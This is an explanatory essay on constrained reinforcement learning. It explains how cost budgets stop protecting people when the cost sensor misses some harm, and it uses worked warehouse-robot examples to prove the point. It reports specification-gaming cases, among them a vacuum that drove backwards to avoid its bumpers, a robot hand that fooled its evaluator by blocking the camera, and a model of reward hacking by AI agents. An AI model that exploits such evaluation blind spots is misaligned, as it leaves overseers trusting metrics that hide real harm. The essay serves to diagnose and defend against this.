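# How unobserved costs limit constrained reinforcement learning

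## What a cost constraint controls in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a simulator, a building, a conversation), receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which represents harm or the use of a scarce resource. The goal is then to maximise reward while keeping the cost under a set limit.

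Designers could instead subtract harm from the reward at a fixed rate and train on the difference. That works if they know the right rate, but they usually don't. A limit such as "at most one collision in two runs" is easier to state and defend than a rate for weighing collisions against deliveries. But the limit applies to the number the designer supplies as the cost, so how much it protects depends on how that number is produced.

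### The constrained problem

A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each available action a in each state s. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward after 100 steps counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, J_R(π).

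The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the reward function and γ. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c(s, a) and a budget d. In the form that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out, the problem is:

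maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

A system can have several costs, each with its own budget.

The inequality constrains an average, so nine episodes without collisions and one with five count the same as one collision in every second episode. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) point out in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a budget above zero lets the policy take costly actions as long as the expected total stays low, while a budget of zero rules those actions out. Costs are discounted as rewards are, so a collision late in a long episode uses less of the budget than an early one. Kushwaha and colleagues describe stricter alternatives: a limit that holds at every step, a cap on the probability of failure, or a limit on the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes. Most algorithms still use the expected total.

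### A robot with a bumper at the front

For example, a warehouse robot might carry boxes from shelves to packing stations and earn a reward of 1 for each delivery. Its designer wants to limit the robot's contact, on any side, with shelves, people and other robots. This contact is the true cost, meaning the harm the designer cares about, whether or not it is recorded. The robot has a bumper that covers only its front and closes a switch on contact. Each time the switch closes, it adds 1 to the recorded cost, which training uses in place of the true cost.

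The bumper is the cost sensor in this example. In other systems, the sensor is a program, a trained classifier or a human labeller. The rear of the robot is a blind spot, a situation in which the sensor records little or none of the harm.

Textbooks use a single symbol, c, for both the true cost and the recorded cost. This causes no problem in theory, where c is defined as the quantity to be limited. In a working system, the designer describes the true cost in a requirements document, but the computer receives the recorded cost.

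### The training loop

The most common way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian, or primal-dual, method, which turns the constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones. In each, the policy trains on the reward minus λ times the recorded cost, where λ is a nonnegative multiplier.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes. For every step, store the state, the action, the reward and the recorded cost. The recorded cost enters here.
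2. Compute the mean recorded cost per episode and compare it with the budget d.
3. Move the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + α × (mean recorded cost − d)), where α is a small step size. The price goes up while the policy is over budget and comes down while it is under.
4. Update the policy to increase reward minus λ times recorded cost. Many implementations also train two "critics", networks that predict future reward and future cost, and both learn from the batch stored in step 1.

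The loop then repeats with the new policy. For finite problems, under mild conditions, finding the best multiplier this way also solves the original constrained problem. This result applies only to the end point of training. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the agent may exceed the budget during training if λ is still too small, and may learn very slowly if λ starts too large.

The following example uses invented numbers to show what the loop does with the front bumper. The robot has three ways of driving, there is no discounting, the budget is 0.5 contacts per episode, and α is 0.2. Each round of training finds the way of driving that scores best at the current penalty per contact.

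| Way of driving | Deliveries | Front contacts | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, forwards | 10 | 2 | 10 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Slow, forwards | 8 | 0.5 | 8 | 7.85 | 7.7 | 7.75 |
| Backwards | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

When λ is zero, the robot drives forwards fast. It records 2 contacts per episode, 1.5 over budget, so λ rises to 0.3. Fast forward driving still scores best, so λ rises again to 0.6, where driving backwards scores best. The recorded cost then drops to zero and λ falls to 0.5, where fast forward driving and driving backwards score the same. A policy that drives forwards fast in a quarter of its episodes and backwards in the rest averages 0.5 recorded contacts and 9.25 deliveries. This is the correct solution to the problem the computer was given. Slow forward driving also meets the budget, but makes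 only 8 deliveries.

The calculation does not include rear contacts. Whether reversing caused one rear contact per episode or thirty, the table, the path of the multiplier and the final policy would be the same. If the bumper went all the way round and reversing caused more than half a contact per episode, slow forward driving would be the only option within the budget.

The argument does not depend on these numbers, because steps 2 to 4 use only what step 1 stored. If two warehouses produce the same states, rewards and recorded costs, training gives the same policy in both, apart from random variation between runs, however much their true costs differ. Unrecorded harm sometimes affects training by lowering the reward. For example, a rear collision that knocks the box off the robot loses a delivery, so training discourages that sort of collision. But it does so in proportion to the lost delivery,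 which may be unrelated to the damage.

The Lagrange multiplier can settle at zero because the best policy stays below the cost budget, which is the usual interpretation, or because the harm has moved to the back of the robot, where the cost signal doesn't measure it.

### The robot vacuum that drove backwards

People who write about badly specified objectives often tell a story about a robot vacuum. In a tweet, a user called Custard Smingleigh described connecting a neural network to a Roomba, with a reward that encouraged speed and discouraged hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards "because there are no bumpers on the back". *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list, includes the story, traces it to the tweet and credits a Tumblr blog for passing it on. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies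 the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

The entry comes with no paper, code or log, so the story is an anecdote. It fits the mechanism exactly, which is presumably why people repeat it, but it doesn't show how often such things happen. It also involved a penalty inside the reward rather than a budget. The two cases are still similar, because at any given value of λ the Lagrangian loop also trains on reward minus a penalty.

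A related case from the same list, which Vamplew published in 2004, involved a Lego robot that earned reward for staying on a track and could turn left, turn right or go forward. It learned to avoid the curve ahead by alternating left and right turns to travel back along a straight stretch. The fault was in the reward, and no cost sensor was involved. But the robot found a way to reverse without a reverse action, so a designer should not assume that an agent will miss a workaround because it is awkward.

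### Origins and present methods

Eitan Altman's 1999 book set out the theory of CMDPs. He showed that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, though it may have to randomise, as the robot does above, and that linear programming can find this policy when the transition probabilities are known. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which applied constraints to neural-network policies. CPO restricts each update so that the predicted cost stays close to the budget throughout training, rather than only after a Lagrange multiplier has settled. In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards that became a standard benchmark. The simulator computes the cost and researchers score algorithms on that same cost, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when the sensor misses something.

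Safe RLHF, published in 2023, applied constrained reinforcement learning to language models. Human raters judge the helpfulness and the harmlessness of answers separately. One model learns to predict the helpfulness judgements and serves as the reward. Another learns to predict the harmlessness judgements and serves as the cost, which a multiplier weights against the reward. Training detects harm only through this cost model. If the raters overlook a kind of harm, the cost model has no examples to learn it from.

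Among methods in current use, Kushwaha and colleagues put Lagrangian versions of the common policy-optimisation algorithms first, followed by CPO and its simplified descendants. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers much the same ground and adds PID control of the multiplier, a control-engineering technique that damps the swings in λ. None of these methods changes where the cost comes from. CPO, for example, needs good estimates of future cost, and it makes them from recorded cost.

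Both works also cover shields, which check each action before the agent carries it out and replace those that look unsafe. A shield doesn't need a budget, but it does need a model of the environment, a definition of the safe states or a supervisor. If that knowledge covers only the area in front of the robot, the shield won't stop the robot from reversing into a shelf.

### Who fails to see the harm

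A cost can be unobserved because the policy lacked information about it when acting, because the training process never received that information, or because the person judging the result didn't have it. These failures have different consequences and remedies.

The least serious case is a cost hidden only from the acting policy. Suppose the warehouse robot has no rear-facing camera, but during training an overhead camera counts every contact and adds it to the recorded cost. The policy still can't tell what is behind it, but it can learn that reversing leads to high costs and stop doing it. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm near two pillars that were missing from the policy's observations but included in the training penalty, and the arm learned to keep its distance. Hao used penalties in the reward rather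 than a constrained method. He argues that a cost would affect the policy through training in the same way, which follows from step 4 of the loop.

A cost constraint cannot teach an agent to avoid harm that never appears as a cost in training. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon in which an agent earns more reward the faster it reaches a goal, and two bridges lead there. In the real world a lion occupies the lower, quicker bridge, but the simulator contains no lion, so the trained policy takes that bridge. Seeing the lion would not help the agent, because nothing in its training attached a cost to lions. Anwar and colleagues propose watching an expert who knows about the lion, inferring from the expert's detour that something is wrong with the lower bridge, and training against a cost based on that inference.

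The person who judges the result may have more information than the training process or only the same information. A manager who reads only the training log sees 0.5 contacts per episode, which is on budget, and misses the same contacts the bumper misses, while a manager who walks the aisles sees the dented shelves. When a human judgement is itself the training signal, the evaluator's mistakes become errors in that signal. The *Specification Gaming Examples* list includes a robot hand, from work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The human evaluator was fooled, and the attempt was counted as a success in training.

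## What a satisfied constraint guarantees when some harm goes unrecorded

A policy that meets its budget has an expected recorded cost of at most d. To say anything about the true cost, the designer also has to know how much harm the sensor missed while that policy ran.

### Recorded cost plus missed cost

Write h(s, a) for the true cost of taking action a in state s, and c(s, a) for the recorded cost, as before. The missed cost of a step is h − c. Summing over an episode, with the usual discounting, gives:

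J_H(π) = J_C(π) + M(π), where M(π) = E[Σ γᵗ (h(sₜ, aₜ) − c(sₜ, aₜ))]

Satisfying the constraint J_C(π) ≤ d guarantees only that J_H(π) ≤ d + M(π), and the training log doesn't contain M(π). False alarms make h − c negative, so they can offset misses in M(π) even though they prevent no harm.

Sometimes a designer can bound the missed cost. Suppose the policy's average missed cost is at most e at every step. The discount factors of an endless episode add up to 1/(1 − γ), so M(π) ≤ e/(1 − γ). With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1.0. If each contact costs 1, this value of e means an average of one unrecorded contact per hundred steps. Even this low rate could let the true cost reach 1.5 under a budget of 0.5, three times the intended limit. The designer could subtract the bound from the budget to leave a safety margin, but e would have to be below 0.005 here, because at 0.005 the margin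 uses up the whole budget.

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove a more general version. Their system, CA-MAMBA, trains a team of agents mostly inside a world model, a learned simulator of the environment. The policy trains on the costs the world model predicts for each step instead of on measured costs. The theorem splits the gap between real and predicted cost into two errors. The first is the error in the predicted cost of the current step. If it averages at most ε_c, it contributes at most ε_c/(1 − γ) over an endless episode, the same expression as above. The second is the error in predicting what happens next, which training on real episodes avoids. It can contribute up to γ c_max ε_P/(1 − γ)², where c_max is the range of the per-step cost and ε_P is the average error in the predicted probabilities. At γ = 0.99, the two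 bounds are 100 ε_c and 9,900 c_max ε_P.

Shmueli and Shperberg could not compute a useful margin because they could not get an informative bound on ε_P from their logs, so they measured the gap between predicted and real cost directly, over the 14 steps that the agents simulate at a time. The world model predicted too little cost in 17 of 18 runs. The shortfall was 33% of the real cost in a StarCraft battle and 35% for a simulated running robot.

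Both errors in the theorem are averages over the states and actions that the policy visits on the real system. A designer normally tests a sensor on recordings from an existing policy or from human drivers, which gives a value of e for that behaviour. Training then shifts the policy towards actions whose recorded cost is low relative to their reward. An action can have a low recorded cost because it is safe or because the sensor misses its harm, so the measured e may be far too small for the new policy. A guarantee requires a value of e that holds for every policy training could reach. A bound on the missed cost of each reachable state and action is enough, but it is much harder to get than an average over a test set.

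### A sensor that works better forwards than in reverse

A second version of the warehouse robot example, again with invented numbers, shows how large the effect can be. The designer has replaced the front bumper with a sensor that records some of the harm in both directions. The share of an action's true harm that the sensor records, called its detection rate, is 0.9 when the robot drives forwards and 0.1 when it reverses. All figures are averages per step, and the budget is 0.2.

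| Action | Reward | True harm | Detection rate | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards, fast | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reverse, fast | 8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Slow | 3 | 0 | none to detect | 0 |

With a perfect sensor, the best policy drives forwards fast 20% of the time and slowly the other 80%. It earns a reward of 4.4 and does 0.2 units of harm. It never reverses, because reversing does as much harm as fast forward driving and earns less.

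With the real sensor, the best policy drives forwards fast 12.5% of the time and reverses the other 87.5%, for a reward of 8.25. Its recorded cost is 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.2, exactly on budget, but its true harm is 1.0, five times the budget. The multiplier settles at 2.5, where both fast actions score 7.75 after the penalty and slow driving scores 3. With a perfect sensor, it would settle at 7. The faulty system's log therefore shows the budget being met, with a lower multiplier and nearly twice the reward of a system with a perfect sensor.

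A robot with no constraint would drive forwards fast all the time, earn a reward of 10 and do 1.0 units of harm. The constraint therefore lowers the reward by 1.75 and leaves the harm unchanged. It could also have increased the harm. If reversing did 2 units of harm at the same detection rate, its recorded cost would be 0.2, and the best policy within the budget would be to reverse all the time. The true harm would then be twice what it was without the constraint.

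In the same example, test recordings would understate the cost that the sensor misses after training. Suppose the designer tested the sensor on an earlier policy that drove forwards fast 19% of the time, reversed 1% of the time and otherwise drove slowly. The sensor would miss a cost of 0.028 per step on those recordings. After training, the same sensor misses 0.8 per step, nearly thirty times as much.

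A sensor with a detection rate of 0.5 in both directions has the same average over the two fast actions, but it behaves quite differently:

| Detection rate, forwards / reverse | Budget | Forwards, fast | Reverse, fast | Slow | Reward | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.2 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.1 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 4.4 | 0.2 |
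| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.2 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0% | 8.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 8 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.02 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 4 | 0.2 |

If the detection rate is p everywhere, recorded cost is p times true cost for every policy. A budget of p × d on recorded cost is therefore equivalent to a budget of d on true cost, so halving the budget fully corrects for the uniform sensor's missed costs. Halving the budget for the uneven sensor only removes the remaining forward driving.

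A much tighter budget works for the uneven sensor. If the lowest detection rate of any harmful action is p_min, true cost is at most the recorded cost divided by p_min, so a budget of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 keeps the true harm at 0.2. The robot then earns 4 instead of 4.4, because it does its permitted amount of harm in the less productive direction. The designer also has to know p_min, the detection rate where the sensor is worst and probably least tested. If p_min is zero, no budget helps, and the robot would reverse all the time even under a budget of zero.

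Differences in detection between actions therefore matter more than a low average detection rate. A sensor that records 5% of harm at the same rate for every action can support an exact constraint, given enough episodes to average out the noise, whereas one that records 90% of the harm in front of it and none behind it cannot. Similarly, Shmueli and Shperberg's CA-MAMBA rescales the estimated cost effects of actions to a standard spread before each policy update, so multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive factor does not change the update, but errors that scale the cost differently from state to state generally do.

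### Measured harm that the policy update never receives

Harm can also go unrestrained when the sensor works and a learned model of the cost does not. CA-MAMBA sets the multiplier from costs measured in real episodes, but it trains the policy on costs that the world model predicts. Shmueli and Shperberg give a one-step example of how this can fail. The budget is zero. A safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and an unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. The data used to train the model contained no example of the harm, so the model predicts a cost of zero for both actions. Training then goes as follows:

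1. The policy update scores the safe action at 0 and the unsafe one at 1 − λ × 0 = 1, whatever the multiplier λ is. It picks the unsafe action.
2. A real episode records a cost of 1, which is 1 over budget.
3. The multiplier rises by its step size, and the loop starts again.

The multiplier grows without limit and the policy never changes. In the training loop of a standard Lagrangian method, this happens when harm is counted in the multiplier update in step 3 but does not affect the policy update in step 4. A cost critic that predicts the same future cost for every action would cause the same failure.

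Shmueli and Shperberg also prove that, over K updates with step size α, the average measured cost exceeds the budget by at most (λ_K − λ_0)/(αK). If the multiplier λ levels off, this bound shrinks to zero as K grows. In the counterexample, the multiplier rises by α at every update, so the bound stays at 1, which equals the violation.

The example assumes that the model never learns the cost. In CA-MAMBA, the new unsafe episodes join the model's training data, so the model can learn the cost from them. It may still fail to in longer tasks, for instance if the harm is rare or if the model can't distinguish the states that lead to it. Shmueli and Shperberg therefore stress recall on the states the policy visits, meaning the share of costly events to which the model assigns a cost. This failure is detectable because the recorded cost stays over budget while the multiplier climbs. If the sensor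 itself misses the harm, the multiplier stays low and no violation appears in the log.

### The multitask problem in economics

Economists studied the same problem in pay before it came up in reinforcement learning. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer (the principal) and a worker (the agent) whose job has some parts that are harder to measure than others. Their first example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would concentrate on what the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills.

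In the model, the worker divides effort among tasks at a private cost C. The employer receives a benefit B that depends on all the tasks, but can pay only for the measured ones. Paying more for a measured task raises the effort on it. If that effort makes work on an unmeasured task more burdensome, the two tasks are substitutes, and the higher pay draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If it makes work on the unmeasured task easier, they are complements, and the higher pay raises effort on both.

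When an employer can measure only the first of two tasks, the best pay rate for that task is B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, divided by a positive factor that allows for risk and noise. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the second task's marginal cost rises with effort on it. C₁₂ is negative if the tasks are complements, which raises the best rate, and positive if they are substitutes, which lowers it. With substitutes, the best rate can be zero or negative even though the employer values the measured task.

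Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme case using a home-improvement contract. The builder divides his time between finishing promptly, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities such as courtesy and attention to detail, which she can't. He cares only about his total time, and he will work up to a certain amount without extra pay. Any bonus for promptness makes him spend all his time on it, and the job is worthless to her without any of the unmeasured qualities. Under a fixed wage he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he follows her instructions. The fixed wage is therefore the best contract of this kind, even if the builder isn't averse to risk.

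In constrained reinforcement learning, the measured task is avoiding recorded harm and the unmeasured task is avoiding unrecorded harm. Driving forward fast and reversing are substitutes for the robot, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other. But suppose driving forward fast also caused floor wear that no sensor records, and the only alternative was to drive slowly. A constraint on contacts would then slow the robot down and also reduce the wear. Whether unrecorded harm makes a constraint useless depends on what else the agent can do to lower the recorded cost.

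The fixed wage has no good counterpart in reinforcement learning. The builder follows instructions when he has no reason to do otherwise, whereas a policy trained without a cost maximises the reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives" carries over better. It means that employers restrict what workers may do when they can't measure the workers' performance. Suppose the designer forbids the robot to reverse fast. The only harmful action left is driving forwards fast, which has a detection rate of 0.9. Under the budget of 0.2, the robot now does this about 22% of the time, earns 4.56 and does 0.22 units of harm. Enforcing this rule requires detecting reversing, which is much easier than detecting rear contacts. The rule should cover the direction of travel and not just the reverse command, because an agent may find another way to go backwards,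 as the Lego robot did.

### Applying the result to AI agents

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask argument to AI agents. In its model, the quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all N, and effort on each dimension improves only that dimension, with diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of these qualities. The weight on a covered dimension combines the evaluation's weight with the designer's true weight, while an uncovered dimension gets only a fraction of the designer's weight.

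From this they prove that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the designer would want, and puts in strictly less whenever the agent's and the designer's allocations both give some effort to every dimension. The uncovered dimensions have the lowest ratio of the agent's weight to the designer's weight. If effort on one of them rose above the designer's choice, effort on every other dimension would have to rise too, which is impossible because total effort is fixed. The proof is sound, but a CMDP only partly meets its assumptions.

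The assumption that training responds to the evaluation clearly holds, since the loop would otherwise do nothing. The assumption that total effort is fixed holds loosely, because the probabilities of the available actions sum to one. But avoiding one harm doesn't necessarily use up anything needed to avoid another. Driving slowly, for example, prevents both front and rear contacts, and a model with separate effort for each dimension rules this out. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken the effect, but argue that some underinvestment remains unless an uncovered dimension is perfectly correlated with the covered ones. They don't model the kind of complements that, in the 1991 paper, make incentives on the measured task more useful.

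The robot example has no diminishing returns, because reward and harm are proportional to the time spent on each action. This makes the result more extreme, and slow driving disappears. The agent's remaining concern for uncovered dimensions is also doubtful, because a policy trained from scratch has none unless the harm lowers the reward. The proposition excludes this limiting case, in which the agent would neglect those dimensions completely.

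The most important assumption to check is that evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has. A CMDP limits a total, and a single number can record that total correctly. For example, a bumper all the way round a robot counts front and rear contacts together, which is enough if the constraint limits total contacts. An evaluator with one output therefore does no harm if it measures what the designer wants to limit, although Wang and Huang object that it gives only one dimension of feedback. Their formal model covers dimensions one at a time, so it leaves out a sensor that records the sum of several dimensions.

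The same doubt applies to the second result, about agents that use tools. It depends on the assumption that the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools give at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of dimensions that evaluation covers tends to zero. That is a reasonable warning for anyone who writes a separate check for each interaction, but it has less force where one measurement catches the harm whichever tools caused it, as a count of deleted files might.

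In a CMDP, a sensor that records the right total corrects reward hacking, so Wang and Huang's description of it as "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug" is too strong there. They also report no experiments, but their method of predicting the direction of the distortion is useful. The simple equivalent for a CMDP is to compare the penalties on a unit of true harm, which equal the multiplier times the detection rate. In the robot example, the penalty is 2.25 for driving forwards and 0.25 for reversing, so a designer who knows the detection rates can predict which way training will push the policy.

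Changing the weights cannot separate two actions whose recorded features are identical. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) studies a related limit in a model where rewards depend only on coarse features of an AI system's output. In this model, the designer cannot elicit some outputs that the system could produce, whatever the reward function and however much computation the designer allows. Combining the outputs of several copies, each with its own reward function, overcomes this limit in some cases.

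### Other limits that can bind first

Many constrained reinforcement learning systems exceed their budgets even though every cost is recorded correctly, so sensing is often not their main weakness.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) assumes that the rewards and costs are known exactly and that only the effects of actions have to be learned, from a simulator. If the policy may exceed the limit by a small error ε, the number of samples needed grows as SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. This is no worse than for a problem without a constraint. If the policy must meet the limit strictly, the number grows as SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²), where ζ is the margin by which the safest policy stays inside the limit. With γ = 0.99, the second expression is 100 times the first when ζ = 10 and 10,000 times when ζ = 1.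 Both expressions leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the dependence on ζ.

In practice, cost critics can also underestimate long-run cost even when the environment supplies the cost of every step, a problem that *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes policies in a driving task that reached almost zero cost and then temporarily violated the constraint again. It attributes such setbacks to small samples, approximations in the update and costs that arise only when the agent touches a hazard.

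Shmueli and Shperberg assigned their StarCraft agents a cost for every lost unit, and the game counts these losses exactly. After 100,000 interactions, no method met a limit of zero losses on any map. CA-MAMBA met 5 of the 12 looser limits. In the battle of eight marines against eight, its multiplier had reached only 0.54 by that point, and the team lost about two units per battle. Fixing the multiplier at 1 lowered losses slightly, to 1.75 units per battle. With the multiplier fixed at 5, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

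Sometimes no policy can meet the budget. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares controllers for heating a building, where the cost measures how far and for how long the temperature is outside a comfortable range. An episode could start outside that range, so every policy had a positive expected cost and none could meet a budget of zero. The multiplier ended at its cap of 100 in all ten runs of the two Lagrangian methods. An engineer who looked only at the multiplier could mistake the impossible budget for the blind cost model in the one-step counterexample.

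A policy can also satisfy a constraint on average cost and still cause rare disasters. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) includes a Lagrangian baseline on a simulated racing task, where its mean cost was 10.73 against a budget of 25. In the first 20 evaluation episodes of each of its two runs, 7 of the 40 episodes (17.5%) were in violation and 1 (2.5%) was a catastrophe, though these rates are rough because the sample is small. Constraining the average does place some limit on disasters. If costs can't be negative and the expected total is at most d, the probability that an episode's total is x or more is at most d/x. With d = 25, an episode with a total cost of 250 could still occur one time in ten.

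In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents choose how long to wait between control signals, and a Lagrangian method penalises predicted violations against a budget of 0.01. On a simulated quadrotor, 35% of events were still hard violations at the best point in training, and 59% were at the end. On a pole-balancing task, the best version had almost no hard violations, but many episodes of the final version ended early. The paper calls this "a failure invisible to the expectation-level constraint signal".

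Some blind spots also do little harm because exploiting them would not increase the reward a policy can earn. Reversing earned the robot 8 per step. If it earned less than about 3.78, with the detection rate still at 0.1, the best policy would mix fast and slow forward driving and never reverse. A sensor can have many gaps of this kind, and closing them would not change the trained policy. Accidental harm there still counts towards the missed cost, but training would not tend to increase it.

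### Which limit is tighter

Subtracting the budget from both sides of the identity separates the causes:

J_H(π) − d = (J_C(π) − d) + M(π)

The first term on the right is the recorded overrun, which a better algorithm, more training or an achievable budget can reduce. The second is the missed cost. When the recorded overrun is larger, as it probably was for the heating controllers, work on the solver or the budget comes first. Once the recorded cost is within the budget, any remaining overrun comes from missed cost. Missed cost is most likely to matter when an action with a low detection rate earns nearly as much reward as the best action the sensor covers. If a single bad episode is unacceptable, the designer needs one of the stricter limits described earlier, even with a perfect sensor.

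The experiments above give little evidence about how often missed cost is the larger term in deployed systems. Most of them score policies with the training cost, as Safety Gym does, so the missed cost is zero by construction. Better solvers don't reduce the missed cost and may increase it. A poor solver that never discovered reversing would leave the robot with a reward of 4.56 and 0.22 units of harm. A solver that finds the true optimum raises the reward to 8.25 and the harm to 1.0, at the same recorded cost.

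## Listing the harms and testing a sensor for each

An unobserved cost doesn't appear in the training log, so a designer has to look for it elsewhere, and this is easiest before training. The designer lists each harm the system could do, names the sensor that would record it, and then causes the harm on purpose to check the sensor's reading.

### The harm-and-sensor table

Each harm gets a row with these entries:

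- the event, defined closely enough that two people watching would count the same number
- the place where it happens
- the sensor that records it
- the delay before the reading reaches the training process
- the detection rate, separately for each type of action that can cause the event
- anyone or anything that can alter the reading, including the agent

Starting from the harms helps a designer find those that no sensor measures. If the designer instead starts from the sensors and asks what each one measures, the resulting table will show no gaps because it will leave out those harms.

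Here is the table for the warehouse robot with the front bumper, before any testing:

| Harm | Event | Place | Sensor | Delay | Detection rate | Who can alter the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a shelf or robot ahead | Contact at the front | Aisles | Bumper switch | None | Forwards: unknown | Service staff; the agent, if its box sticks out past the bumper |
| Hitting a shelf or robot behind | Contact at the rear | Aisles, packing stations | (empty) | (empty) | Reversing: 0 | (empty) |
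| Scraping a shelf | Contact at the side | Ends of aisles | (empty) | (empty) | Turning: 0 | (empty) |
| Touching a person | Any contact, however light | Anywhere | Bumper switch, front only | None | Forwards: unknown; otherwise 0 | As in the first row |
| Breaking the goods | Item broken on arrival | Customer's address | Returns desk, not linked to training | Days | Unknown | Returns staff |
| Wearing out the floor | Loss of floor coating | Busy aisles | (empty) | (empty) | Driving fast: 0 | (empty) |

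Three rows have no sensor, so the designer can enter a detection rate of zero for each without a test. The row for broken goods has a sensor, but its readings never reach the training process. Even if they did, they would arrive long after the episode, so training would need one of the methods for harm that is reported late.

The row for touching a person is more worrying than the empty rows because it looks complete. A bumper switch needs some force to close, and a touch that matters to a person may be too light to close it.

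The designer defined the true cost to cover only contact, so it leaves out the last two harms. Once these harms are listed, the designer must decide whether to add a sensor, forbid the action that causes the harm, or write down why the harm is acceptable.

### Omitted harms and underestimated harms

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that plan or learn with a learned simulator, distinguishes two ways that training can fail to fully account for a harm. A harm is omitted when the reward, cost and constraint contain no term for it. It is underestimated when the cost includes it but the predicted state or cost makes it look smaller than it is. Both faults can lead to the same accident, but they need different repairs. Wang and colleagues therefore assign each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, so that engineers don't retrain an accurate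 model when the objective was incomplete, or rewrite a complete objective when the model was inaccurate.

The distinction between omitting a harm and underestimating it applies to sensors as well as predictions. The recorded cost omits floor wear. It underestimates light contact at the front, because it has a term for that contact but the switch sometimes fails to close. The requirements document includes rear contact ("on any side"), but no part of the recorded cost can respond to it, so in practice it is omitted.

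To check whether a sensor underestimates a harm, the designer causes the harm in known amounts and compares the sensor's readings with them. Twenty pushes against a post should add 20 to the recorded cost. If the shortfall is the same for every action, the designer can correct for it with a smaller budget, as the previous section showed.

That comparison can't reveal a harm that nobody thought to test for. Comparing predicted cost with recorded cost, as Shmueli and Shperberg did for their world model, can't reveal it either, because an omitted harm is missing from both numbers. To find omissions, someone has to list harms without looking at the cost function, using repair bills, injury reports, complaints, or an hour of watching the robot work. The designer then asks which recorded number each harm would have changed, and counts the harm as omitted if it would have changed none.

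Experiments that score policies on the training cost can't reveal omissions either, as Wang and colleagues note of studies of safe model-based learning.

### What AMLAS-RL asks for

Safety engineers already have methods for deriving requirements from hazards. One of them, AMLAS, guides a team in building a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. The adapted version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages: scoping, requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. If any stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

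The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The team begins with a HAZOP, a hazard study in which people ask what would happen if each quantity in the design were too high, too low, late or reversed. From this, the team finds that about 20 timesteps in unsafe zones could put the goods at substantial risk. The resulting requirements are that the vehicle must reach the goal before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle on no more than 10% of missions.

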